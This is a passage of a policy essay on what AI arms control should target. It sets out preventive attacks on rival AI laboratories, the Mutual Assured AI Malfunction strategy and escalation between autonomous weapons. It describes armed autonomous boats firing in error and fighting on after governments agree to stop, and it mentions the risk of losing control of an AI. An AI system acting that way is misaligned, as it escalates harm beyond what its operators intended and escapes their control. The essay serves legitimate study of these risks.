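# What AI Arms Control Should Target: The Race for Decisive Advantage or Escalation on the Battlefield

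## Two ways AI could lead to war, and two kinds of limit

Arms control is the practice by which states, even hostile ones, agree to restrain their own armaments. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define it to cover every stage of a weapon's life, from research and production to fielding and use in battle. Proposals to extend it to artificial intelligence (AI) differ in what they would limit. Some would limit how powerful AI systems may become and who may build them. Others would limit only what armed forces may let an AI system do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, lean towards limits on military use. They think their field's attention to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, may leave more immediate military dangers unaddressed.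 The disagreement rests on two different accounts of how AI could bring major powers to war.

### A laboratory and a strait

Suppose an intelligence service tells its government that a rival country's leading AI laboratory has handed most of its research to its own AI system, and that each version now designs a better successor. The analysts expect that within a year the rival will be too far ahead to catch. Neither country has mobilised its forces, and relations are no worse than usual. But the briefing lists the rival's data centres, and the power lines that feed them, as possible targets.

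Now suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait with armed, uncrewed boats. One navy's boat swerves around a fishing net and crosses a line that the other navy's software treats as a boundary. One of the other navy's boats fires. The first navy's software classifies the shot as an attack and fires back. Within two minutes, thirty boats have joined in and a shore battery has launched missiles at a crewed frigate. Both defence ministers learn of the battle after it has started.

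A government might attack a rival because it fears the rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every other state, including nuclear powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a state with such a lead could replace international anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with hierarchy. Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), lists what advocates of AI have claimed it could provide: attacks that no other state could withstand, defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. Whether AI could do any of this to a well-armed nuclear power is disputed, but Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs matter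 more than the facts when they decide whether to attack.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the same belief is a reason not to race. Anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, and who thinks that states put survival first, should also expect a race to raise the risk of great-power war.

If the government bombs the data centres, the attack is preventive, meaning that the government strikes now because it expects to be weaker later. An attack is pre-emptive when the attacker believes the other side is about to strike. The distinction matters legally because pre-emption may be lawful, while prevention alone usually is not. Mueller deliberately uses "preventive attack" loosely, to include cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as missiles.

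Neither navy in the strait wanted a battle. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows beyond what either government intended, and it is called flash escalation when automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the mechanism. A human captain can follow a vague order to hold a claim without starting a war, whereas an autonomous boat follows its programming even when doing so no longer makes sense. The other side cannot tell whether a shot was a government's signal or a malfunction. A boat operating without a radio link may also go on fighting after both governments have agreed to stop. AI systems have become much better at reading context since 2021, which weakens the comparison with the captain,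 but the problems of signalling and recall do not depend on how capable the boat is.

### What arms control is for

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, American strategists, gave arms control three aims in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, summarises them as avoiding a war that neither side wants, keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of any war that occurs. These aims don't require the two sides to be friends, or even to have fewer weapons. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960), Schelling wanted each side's retaliatory forces to become "less accident-prone, less in need of striking quickly", and saw that enemies might help each other achieve this.

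This work gave rise to the ideas of arms-race stability, in which neither side gains by rushing to build more or faster, and crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), an essay on Schelling, reports that analysts increasingly judge AI by such standards, but it questions how far those standards can be relied on.

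*Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) treats the two ideas as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears a nuclear first strike can fire its own weapons within minutes, raise its alert level within hours, redeploy existing missiles within months, or build new ones over years. The slow responses can create the conditions for the fast ones. In early 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer, and Acton counts this among the reasons he sent missiles to Cuba.

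Acton's definitions fit the case of the strait better than that of the laboratory. They concern nuclear forces, and they count a build-up as unstable only if a state builds because it fears that its opponent would gain by using nuclear weapons first in a crisis. The government with the briefing folder has a broader fear of permanent inferiority, which could arise without any crisis. Jervis (1991), in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, found this gap in the original theory, which focused on pre-emption and paid less attention to preventive war.

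The usual analysis compares the result of striking first with the result of taking the first blow. Jervis pointed out that a state also cares how well it will do if peace lasts. Put as a formula, a state attacks if

*F* > *p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *P*

where *F* is the value of a war it starts, *S* the value of a war the rival starts, *P* the value of continued peace, and *p* the chance that the rival attacks if the state waits.

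A made-up example illustrates how the two scenes differ. Let peace be worth 0, a war the state starts (*F*) −90, and a war the rival starts −100. Attacking then makes sense only if the state is more than 90 per cent sure that the rival will attack. Now suppose the first salvo could sink most of the enemy's fleet, raising *F* to −20. Any suspicion above 20 per cent would then justify attacking, which is the crisis instability that Schelling worried about.

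Suppose *F* is again −90 and only the value of peace changes. If leaders think that life under a rival's superiority would be worth −95, attacking beats waiting at every value of *p*, including zero. The state would then attack even a rival that it knows has no plan to attack. Reassurance about the rival's present intentions would not help, because the state is attacking to avoid the future it expects.

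The formula does not cover flash escalation, because the shooting spreads before any leader makes the comparison. Jervis quotes the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who ranked crisis instability low among the causes of war on the assumption, which automation puts in doubt, that leaders remain "consciously in control of events".

### What each limit would break

Two of the proposed limits apply to how AI is made. A compute limit caps the computing power used to train or run AI systems, or requires that it be reported. A lab limit restricts what an AI developer may build, for example by requiring a licence, testing or a halt at a set capability. The third limit, a use restriction, governs what a military may let an AI system do, whoever built the system. For instance, a navy might accept rules on how its autonomous ships behave near foreign vessels.

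Use restrictions have the longer history. Lamberth and Scharre count six arms control agreements that European powers signed between 1868 and 1936, on exploding bullets, poison gas, aircraft, submarines and other products of the industrial age. Some restricted what armies could build and others restricted how they could fight, but none was meant to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. A compute limit applies much earlier in a weapon's development than those treaties did. Its closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to keep the technology underlying a weapon from spreading to more countries.

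The table follows each scene from its first event to general war.

| Chain | Link | Compute limit | Lab limit | Use restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | A laboratory's AI speeds up its own improvement | Breaks it, if the cap is low enough | Breaks it, if the halt comes early enough | No effect |
| Race | A rival government expects lasting inferiority | Weakens it, if the rival can check the cap | Weakens it, if the rival trusts the tests | No effect |
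| Race | The rival attacks laboratories or data centres | No effect once leaders have decided | No effect once leaders have decided | No effect |
| Race | The other state retaliates and the war spreads | No effect | No effect | Weakens it, if people control the response |
| Escalation | Armed autonomous systems from two sides meet | No effect | No effect | Breaks it, if both sides keep them apart |
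| Escalation | One system fires in error | No effect | Weakens it, if required tests cover military systems | Weakens it, if a person must approve fire |
| Escalation | Other systems answer within seconds | No effect | No effect | Breaks it, if return fire needs a person's approval |
| Escalation | A government fears a larger strike and pre-empts | No effect | No effect | Weakens it, if warning and launch decisions stay with people |

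Compute limits do little to reduce the danger in the strait because battlefield AI needs little computing power. Lamberth and Scharre explain that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, while running a finished model takes far less. They conclude that controlling computing power works well during training but poorly afterwards. A cap on giant training runs would therefore not affect the targeting software on a patrol boat.

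Use restrictions fail for another reason when a government is deciding whether to attack before its rival gains a decisive advantage. The rival's promise to limit how it uses AI doesn't reduce its capabilities, and it could break the promise at any time once it had the advantage. The government knows this, so the promise gives it little more reason to wait.

Most of the "if" clauses in the table depend on checking compliance, which is difficult. A state can change a weapon's software after the inspectors have left. Outsiders probably could not see what part AI plays in a rival's nuclear command and control, the sensors, communications and procedures by which a state detects an attack and orders a launch. Limits are also not the only remedy for the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American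 AI industry hard to cripple and preparing counters to whatever a rival fields, without restricting the pace of AI at all. The aim is to make both attacking and reaching AGI first look less rewarding.

### Three objections

Horowitz and Scharre deny that militaries are in an AI arms race. Writing in January 2021, they found military spending on AI relatively modest and thought the pattern looked like the routine adoption of computers and networks in previous decades. If they are right, a race may be the wrong starting point for arms control.

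The description was reasonable for armed forces at the time, but rejecting the label does not rule out either path to war. The race in the laboratory scene does not depend on military budgets. Private companies do most of the racing, and governments need only believe that the winner will dominate. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In the strait, ordinary modernisation is enough to fill the water with autonomous boats. The CNAS paper itself warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which competition could lead militaries to cut testing short for fear that others will deploy first.

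A more damaging objection is that AI cannot be counted. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy in July, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can tally and cap. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but a single AI model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and no inventory would show the difference. (According to a note at the end of the paper, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from a conversation with one of the two authors.) Dodge and Hochberg would instead have the United States deny China and its partners the inputs to AI: chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and trained people.

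Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, give a more careful version. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is deeply integrated into both economies and armed forces. Only intrusive inspections can detect cheating when the uses look alike, but because AI is so widely integrated, those inspections would expose far more than the system being inspected. Nuclear inspectors in a power plant learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft, but inspectors with access to a leading AI model's code and data might learn a great deal about the country's armed forces and industry.

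This is a strong case against a treaty that limits "AI" as such, but a much weaker one against limits on something visible. A use restriction can govern behaviour, as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement did when it regulated dangerous manoeuvres between American and Soviet ships. It can also govern hardware. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. Several Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile because nobody could easily verify which ones carried nuclear warheads.

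States can also create a visible difference where none exists. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets, which were at first deployed in the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s, the militaries had moved their missiles into hardened silos in remote areas, while the space agencies kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Separate hardware or required markers might do the same for military AI. Vaynman and Volpe want a "cartel" of leading states and companies to enforce such standards.

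A compute limit works by counting chips. Dodge and Hochberg argue that computing time cannot be inspected or capped either, citing smuggling cases and Chinese access to restricted chips through cloud services. Yet their own policy of denial also requires someone to track these chips. Blocking a sale is easier than inspecting a rival's data centre, so a treaty faces the harder task. But if denial works, the state that is falling behind sees less value in waiting, which is what drives a preventive attack. Dodge and Hochberg do not weigh this risk.

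The remaining objection is that the two chains may not be separate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing speeds up the automation of warfare and so makes crises harder to manage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise predicts that competition in autonomous weapons will raise the chance of escalation. If racing fills the strait with armed boats, a compute limit could protect the strait, and several "no effect" entries in the table are wrong. The formula and the table cannot settle this, because it depends on how strongly the race for advanced AI influences what armies hand over to machines and on how far each chain is likely to run.

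## Attacking a rival's AI programme before it succeeds

An expected shift in power can lead to war even when both governments know of a deal that would suit them better than fighting. A government considering bombing its rival's data centres could ask for such a deal instead. The rival might offer trade concessions, or a share of the income from its AI, in return for peace. Both countries would lose lives, money and trade in a war, so some division of whatever they are quarrelling about should suit both better.

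The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A country that is growing stronger can offer a good deal today, but it cannot credibly promise to honour it, because no higher authority will hold it to the deal once it is strong enough to demand better terms. The declining country can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell's work as the standard example of how bargaining can fail and lead to war even when both sides have complete information.

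### When waiting is worse than war

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to each of them. If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability *p* and suffers losses worth *c* whether or not it wins, so war is worth *p* − *c* to it. The result of the war is permanent.

If the state waits, its prospects have two parts. For the present, the best it can hope for is that the rising state concedes everything, which is worth 1. Later, its chance of winning a war will be only *q*. The rising state will then offer just enough to make fighting pointless, which is *q* − *c*, or nothing at all if that number is negative. Let *d* be the weight the declining state puts on the future and 1 − *d* the weight it puts on the present. It attacks if

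*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d* × max(0, *q* − *c*)

The table gives three cases with invented numbers. In each, the declining state has an even chance of winning now (*p* = 0.5) and cares mostly about the future (*d* = 0.9).

| Situation | Cost of war *c* | Later chance of winning *q* | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival will be far ahead | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Attack |
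| The rival will be slightly ahead | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.415 | Wait |
| The rival will be far ahead and has nuclear weapons | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Wait |

When the rival will be far ahead, it cannot prevent an attack even by conceding everything today, because the present makes up only a tenth of what the declining state cares about. The rival would also have to give up some of its future gains, which it can't credibly promise to do.

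A compute limit works by raising *q*. It doesn't change the cost of war or the rival's intentions, but if it keeps the rival from pulling far ahead, the declining state moves from the first case to the second and has a reason to wait. The margin is thin, at 0.415 against 0.40. With these numbers, attacking is the better choice whenever *q* is below about 0.43, so a cap that still let the rival build a moderate lead would fail. The decision also depends on the *q* that leaders expect, so a rival that obeyed a cap in secret would be no safer for doing so.

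The threshold is this strict partly because the rising state has all the bargaining power in the model. If the two states later split evenly what they save by not fighting, the declining state gets *q* instead of *q* − *c*, and attacking is better only when *q* falls below a third. The length of the rival's lead also matters, because if leaders expect to catch up soon, the period when they are behind takes up less of the future. If its weight *d* is lowered to 0.5 in the first case, waiting is worth 0.50, more than the 0.40 from attacking.

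The formula assigns zero to losing the whole dispute and then living in peace. With that value, no shift in power is large enough to justify attacking a nuclear power once the cost of war reaches 0.4, because waiting is always worth at least 0.10. (A full nuclear exchange would be far above 0.45 on this scale, so that figure is best read as a conventional war plus some risk of a nuclear one.) Leaders who expect losing to end their state would value it below zero. At −0.1, waiting is worth 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01, and attacking becomes the better choice.

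### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They released the study in May 2025 as a working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and RAND, an American research organisation, published the final version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

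Their framework has four variables, according to a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*). These correspond roughly to the terms of the formula. The size of the shift sets *q*, and its speed and duration determine how much of the future it makes worse. The effectiveness of an attack is *p*, and its cost is *c*. The belief that conflict is inevitable determines how far below zero the value of life under a stronger rival would be. Burdette and Demelash include in this belief the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without using force.

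Leaders would probably have to hold several of these beliefs at once to order an attack. In a passage that Clark quotes, the RAND researchers describe leaders who might "roll the iron dice". Such leaders would have to believe that AGI will shift the balance of power decisively and irrevocably, that this will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force can prevent it, and that the attack won't lead to a general war with the same result. If each belief had an even chance of taking hold, independently of the others, leaders would hold all four about 6 per cent of the time. But the beliefs are not independent. A leader who is convinced that AGI will be decisive may also be quicker to assume that the enemy will use it, while one who thinks AGI is close may doubt that bombing a few buildings would stop it.

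The most important unknown is probably how quickly AI will change armies and economies. If the change takes years, as it did with earlier technologies, a government that is behind has time to catch up and little reason to risk an attack. If AI systems start improving themselves and the military balance shifts within months, the pressure to attack rises sharply. Clark concludes that the risk depends mainly on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. Advocates who persuade a government that AGI will be decisive may therefore also persuade it to attack.

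Leaders may overestimate what AGI can do in war. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that first-mover advantages are smaller than they seem, because armies adapt to each other and even a perfect intelligence would face the obstacles that already make decisive victory between great powers rare. Leaders who accepted this would feel less need to race or to strike. But the argument is about warfare, so it addresses less of what a state might fear from a rival with explosive economic growth.

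*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives a different reason for doubting that a preventive war will happen: policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. But their disbelief could end quickly. The article argues that an attack would become much more likely if a rival's leading AI systems were visibly improving themselves at an accelerating rate, and notes that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. If this is right, the low probability that Burdette and Demelash report may be less accurate once policymakers take superintelligence seriously.

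### The leader may be the attacker

Burdette and Demelash conclude that states are more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The more familiar scenario is a desperate laggard attacking the leader.

The formula suggests why. A state that already has AGI might expect to win a war easily and with small losses, say with *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, so that attacking is worth 0.80. If its rival is about to catch up, which would lower *q* to 0.5, waiting is worth 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. The leader would therefore attack just to keep its rival from drawing level. A laggard, by contrast, would have to attack a rival whose technology is already better than its own, without being sure how much better.

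Some people in Washington already discuss attacking a Chinese AI programme. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a former White House official, has called on American agencies to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against Chinese AGI, including espionage and strikes on data centres, according to a South China Morning Post article excerpted in Quick Luddite Notes' *Look who wants to start another war!* He wants the agencies to plan which facilities to hit and with what weapons, and to weigh the risk of a general war between the two countries. One analyst's proposal to prepare is not evidence that any government intends to attack, but it does suggest that people are starting to treat such attacks as a real possibility.

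In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Because that war had already begun, the bombing is little evidence of whether a state would start one over AI.

If the monopoly finding is right, the danger continues after somebody wins the race. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that AI risks in general can materialise at many stages, including long after AGI exists. A compute limit that slowed one side more than the other, and so only decided who got AGI first, could therefore fail to reduce the danger in the riskier phase that follows.

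Katzke and Futerman focus more on the state that is behind. They see only three possible exceptions to their claim that racing for superintelligence invites war. Rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, the project might stay secret, or rivals might think they can still win. Katzke and Futerman reject the first because it contradicts the assumption that states understand what is at stake, and the second because such a project would be too large to hide. The third requires a close race in which neither side can be confident of winning.

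That last exception is a problem for anyone who hopes to race safely by building a big lead, because the bigger the lead, the less the rival expects to gain by waiting. A narrow lead makes preventive attack less attractive, but it also gives both countries a reason to cut corners on safety, and Katzke and Futerman count loss of control over the AI as the next barrier a would-be winner has to overcome, followed by the concentration of power within the winning state.

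Their case against racing is sound, but it shows only why a government might attack, not how likely an attack is. A government can have good reason to fear a rival's AI and still conclude that every way of attacking it would be worse than not attacking. Patell and Guest note that estimates of the likelihood vary widely, with supporters of deterrence by sabotage at the high end and RAND's Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

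### Fear of being trampled

A state might try to remove its rivals' motive to attack by convincing them that they would have nothing to fear from its victory. Patell and Guest examine this for the United States. They define "trampling" as using AI to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as choosing not to do so even with a decisive strategic advantage. They are not sure such an advantage is possible, but they worry that an adversary might believe it is and attack, even at the risk of nuclear war.

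A promise of restraint faces a severe form of the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described. A country's good behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would behave once no one could constrain it. A financial penalty that looks serious now may be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. The country's leaders can also be replaced, or can change their minds once domination is within reach.

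Patell and Guest put numbers on this last worry. Let *c* be the rival's loss from fighting now, *V* its loss if the United States tramples it, and *t* the chance that a restrained United States turns aggressive after gaining its advantage. Not fighting costs the rival *t* × *V* on average, so it holds back only if

*t* ≤ *c* / *V*

If being dominated is ten times as bad as fighting now, the rival attacks as soon as it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that US intentions will turn hostile, even if it entirely trusts the current president.

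The model assumes that *V* is larger than *c*, which may not be true between nuclear powers. A preventive war that ended in a full nuclear exchange might be as bad as anything a dominant rival would do. In that case *c* / *V* would be at least 1, and no suspicion, however strong, could justify the attack. A nuclear state's decision may depend more on how its leaders compare domination with devastation than on any estimate of AI's capabilities. It also depends on whether they expect the attack to bring nuclear retaliation, and whether they think advanced AI could one day disarm them.

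Gestures of goodwill do not help much. If a state spends a fortune to signal good intentions, its rival learns nothing, because an aggressive state would gladly spend as much and has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war. A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its word works better in principle, provided it exceeds the gains from domination, but public promises rarely carry a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state with a decisive advantage might not care what other governments thought of it.

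One of Patell and Guest's more practical ideas is to keep American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if Washington attacked the adversary. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to strike the host and the adversary at the same time. They also suggest writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, giving Congress more say over first strikes, and building weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. They concede that some of these ideas depend on technology that does not exist, and that Washington is very unlikely to accept the most demanding ones today.

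Their case is stronger if the rival is uncertain, because restraint that could never convince a certain adversary might then be enough. The rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that Washington would use it to trample anybody. Suppose it puts the first two at 50 per cent each, and the third at 60 per cent if the first two hold. It then faces a 15 per cent chance of being trampled, which is above the 10 per cent threshold. If modest measures cut the third probability to 30 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 7.5 per cent and the rival would wait.

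The rival will doubt American companies as well as the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program made by Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. Beijing may therefore give little weight to a company's assurance that it has no military ambitions.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want each state to be able to stop the other's bid for dominance, so that neither tries. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy. They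 would combine MAIM with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and building up each country's own economy and armed forces.

The sabotage can escalate in steps. A state first spies on its rival to find out how far the project has got. If it sees something alarming, it can interfere covertly, for example by using hackers or an insider to corrupt a training run so that the rival blames a software fault. It could then move to open cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and finally to physical strikes on the data centres.

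The formula can illustrate why the lower steps are attractive. In the earlier example of the nuclear-armed rival, war was worth 0.05 and waiting 0.10. If sabotage could delay the rival enough to reduce the weight of the bad future from 0.9 to 0.6, waiting would be worth up to 0.40, so the delay would be worth up to 0.30 to the state. Nuclear weapons might therefore deter an invasion but not sabotage, such as the hacking of a cooling system.

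The calculation changes if sabotage could escalate to nuclear war. If the losses from that war would be ten times the value of an even chance of winning the dispute, *c* is 5 and the value of war is −4.5. Even sabotage with no other drawback would then be a mistake if it carried more than about a 6 per cent risk of setting off that war. MAIM therefore depends on keeping sabotage limited, and on the victim agreeing about what counts as limited.

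*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, analyses a series of games between the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, the outcome that the players' incentives most strongly lead to. This supports Hendrycks and co-authors on the incentives, but states that keep sabotaging each other are not deterring each other, because deterrence succeeds when nobody has to carry out the threat.

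Most of the criticism of MAIM concerns detection, red lines and how long the effects of an attack would last.

Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that intelligence about a rival's AI progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Spies and satellites can find a large data centre, but the building looks the same whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a superintelligence. Oscar Delaney, in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise argues that whether MAIM works depends partly on China's ability to track American progress. Delaney mostly considers China as the attacker, but adds that Russia may have more reason to turn to sabotage because it has no other way to compete in AI.

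A supporter of MAIM could reply that covert sabotage needs less certainty than war does, because corrupting the wrong training run is an expensive nuisance, while bombing the wrong building could start a war. That is a fair answer for the lower steps of the escalation ladder, but not for the top, where a state would need the best information and would probably have the least time to get it.

Red lines are harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons. Both sides recognise a missile launch as a distinct event, but AI systems improve gradually, and no particular version is clearly the one that must not exist. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on MAIM and its policy implications, warns in a passage Mazarr later quoted that the difficulty of recognising the critical moment could make the balance "highly unstable", with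 each side watching the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

The two governments could agree on a marker, most plausibly the event in the briefing folder, when a laboratory hands most of its AI research to AI. But this happens inside a company's software, and it too comes in degrees. A laboratory may let AI write most of its code long before it lets AI choose the experiments. Deterrence can survive some ambiguity, since a state that doesn't know exactly where the line is may stay well back from it. But the state may equally conclude that it has already crossed the line and should hurry.

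A strike destroys chips and buildings but leaves the researchers, their methods and any copies of the model stored elsewhere, so the rival can rebuild in secret or underground. Repeated sabotage might keep it behind, and the delay could be useful if governments used it to negotiate. But each attack gives the victim another reason to finish first. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before being hit could then block the attack and so defeat the other side's deterrent. On this view, the threat of sabotage encourages the speed and secrecy it was supposed to discourage.

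Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue, in a line Patell and Guest quote, that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If they are right, MAIM's flaws matter less, because every alternative that depends on trust is worse. Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja don't consider whether a state could build that trust deliberately. The objection is a good one, but Patell and Guest's own model shows how much trust a state would have to build if its rival expects the worst.

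MAIM is better as a description of states' real incentives than as a stable policy. States will probably spy on and interfere with each other's AI laboratories whatever anyone recommends, but a policy that relies on this makes the world's safety depend on states judging correctly when to stop.

### Surviving the race instead of stopping it

RAND researchers have proposed two alternatives. One is Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, which combines a hardened AI industry with counters to a rival's weapons. It also aims to keep as many options as possible open for decision-makers once AGI exists.

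In the formula, making data centres harder to destroy reduces *p*, the chance that an attack succeeds. If a war would do little damage and the rival will be far ahead, attacking is no longer worthwhile once *p* falls to 0.2. Burdette and Demelash, quoted by Clark, similarly call for "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Preparing counters, the other half of Rideout, raises *q* for the country that does it. If the United States expects to cope with Chinese AI weapons even when it is behind, it has less reason to attack China first.

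Unlike a treaty, resilience doesn't require anyone else's consent, but a rival that sees the hardening under way may decide to strike before it is finished. Hardening also protects the leader's programme without making the leader any less frightening, so *q* for the other side stays as low as before. A state that can no longer destroy the data centres might attack other targets, such as chip factories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, whose status is disputed.

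Rideout also conflicts with MAIM, which requires each side's projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage, much as nuclear deterrence requires cities to remain vulnerable to missiles. If both powers successfully hardened their data centres, neither could use force to stop the other's bid for dominance. Frelinger and Mueller would accept this because they don't rely on the threat of attack to keep the peace, but someone who expects the winner of the race to dominate everybody else would find it much harder to accept.

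Mazarr's alternative to MAIM combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. The two powers would avoid the most threatening steps and give each other evidence of their restraint. This addresses the fear behind a preventive attack more directly than hardening does, but the assurances are needed because the balance of power is changing, and they have to hold as it changes.

In another RAND model, two rival countries each decide whether to accelerate AGI development by weighing the perceived advantage of being first against the perceived risks. RAND says the result could be a prisoner's dilemma. Each country fears that slowing down will give the other a decisive advantage, so both accelerate, even though both might be better off holding back.

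Suppose two countries each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so a promise alone to hold back is worthless. Now suppose leaders believe that even a country racing alone might lose control of its AI, and that this risk lowers its payoff from 4 to 2. Each country now does better by holding back if the other holds back (3 against 2), but still does better by accelerating if the other accelerates (1 against 0). The two can therefore cooperate, but only if each can see what the other is doing.

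Root reaches a comparable result by extending the US–China games to include the accumulated risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to other actors. Shared danger could make cooperation possible where the earlier games led to sabotage. This depends on both governments taking those risks seriously. If only one does, it has an incentive to hold back, and its rival has an incentive to exploit that restraint.

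A limit on computing power has an advantage over the alternatives because chips are easier to observe than intentions or software. Mazarr objects that nobody can tell when a rival's AI has become dangerous. This is a strong objection to threatening an attack at that moment, but a weaker one to a compute limit, which can be set well below the danger point without anyone knowing exactly where that point is. Outsiders must still be able to find the chips, though, and dispersing them among many protected sites, as the resilience strategy recommends, would make that harder.

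## Could advanced AI disarm a nuclear power?

A nuclear-armed country that falls far behind in AI can still destroy its rival's cities. The rival gains a decisive strategic advantage only if it can destroy the country's nuclear weapons before launch or stop them in flight. In Katzke and Futerman's argument, superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's threat to retaliate, and do so in a sudden leap, because other states could match gradual gains with their own AI projects.

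Even a small second-strike force, meaning the weapons a state could still fire after an attack, protects a country well. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a minuscule economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker. An economic boom driven by AI would not change this.

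### How good the strike has to be

Suppose the defender has 100 launchers with one missile each, and the attacker destroys each launcher with probability *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 launchers is *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that at least one survives | Chance that three or more survive |
|---|---|---|---|
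| 95% | 5 | 99.4% | 88% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.02% |

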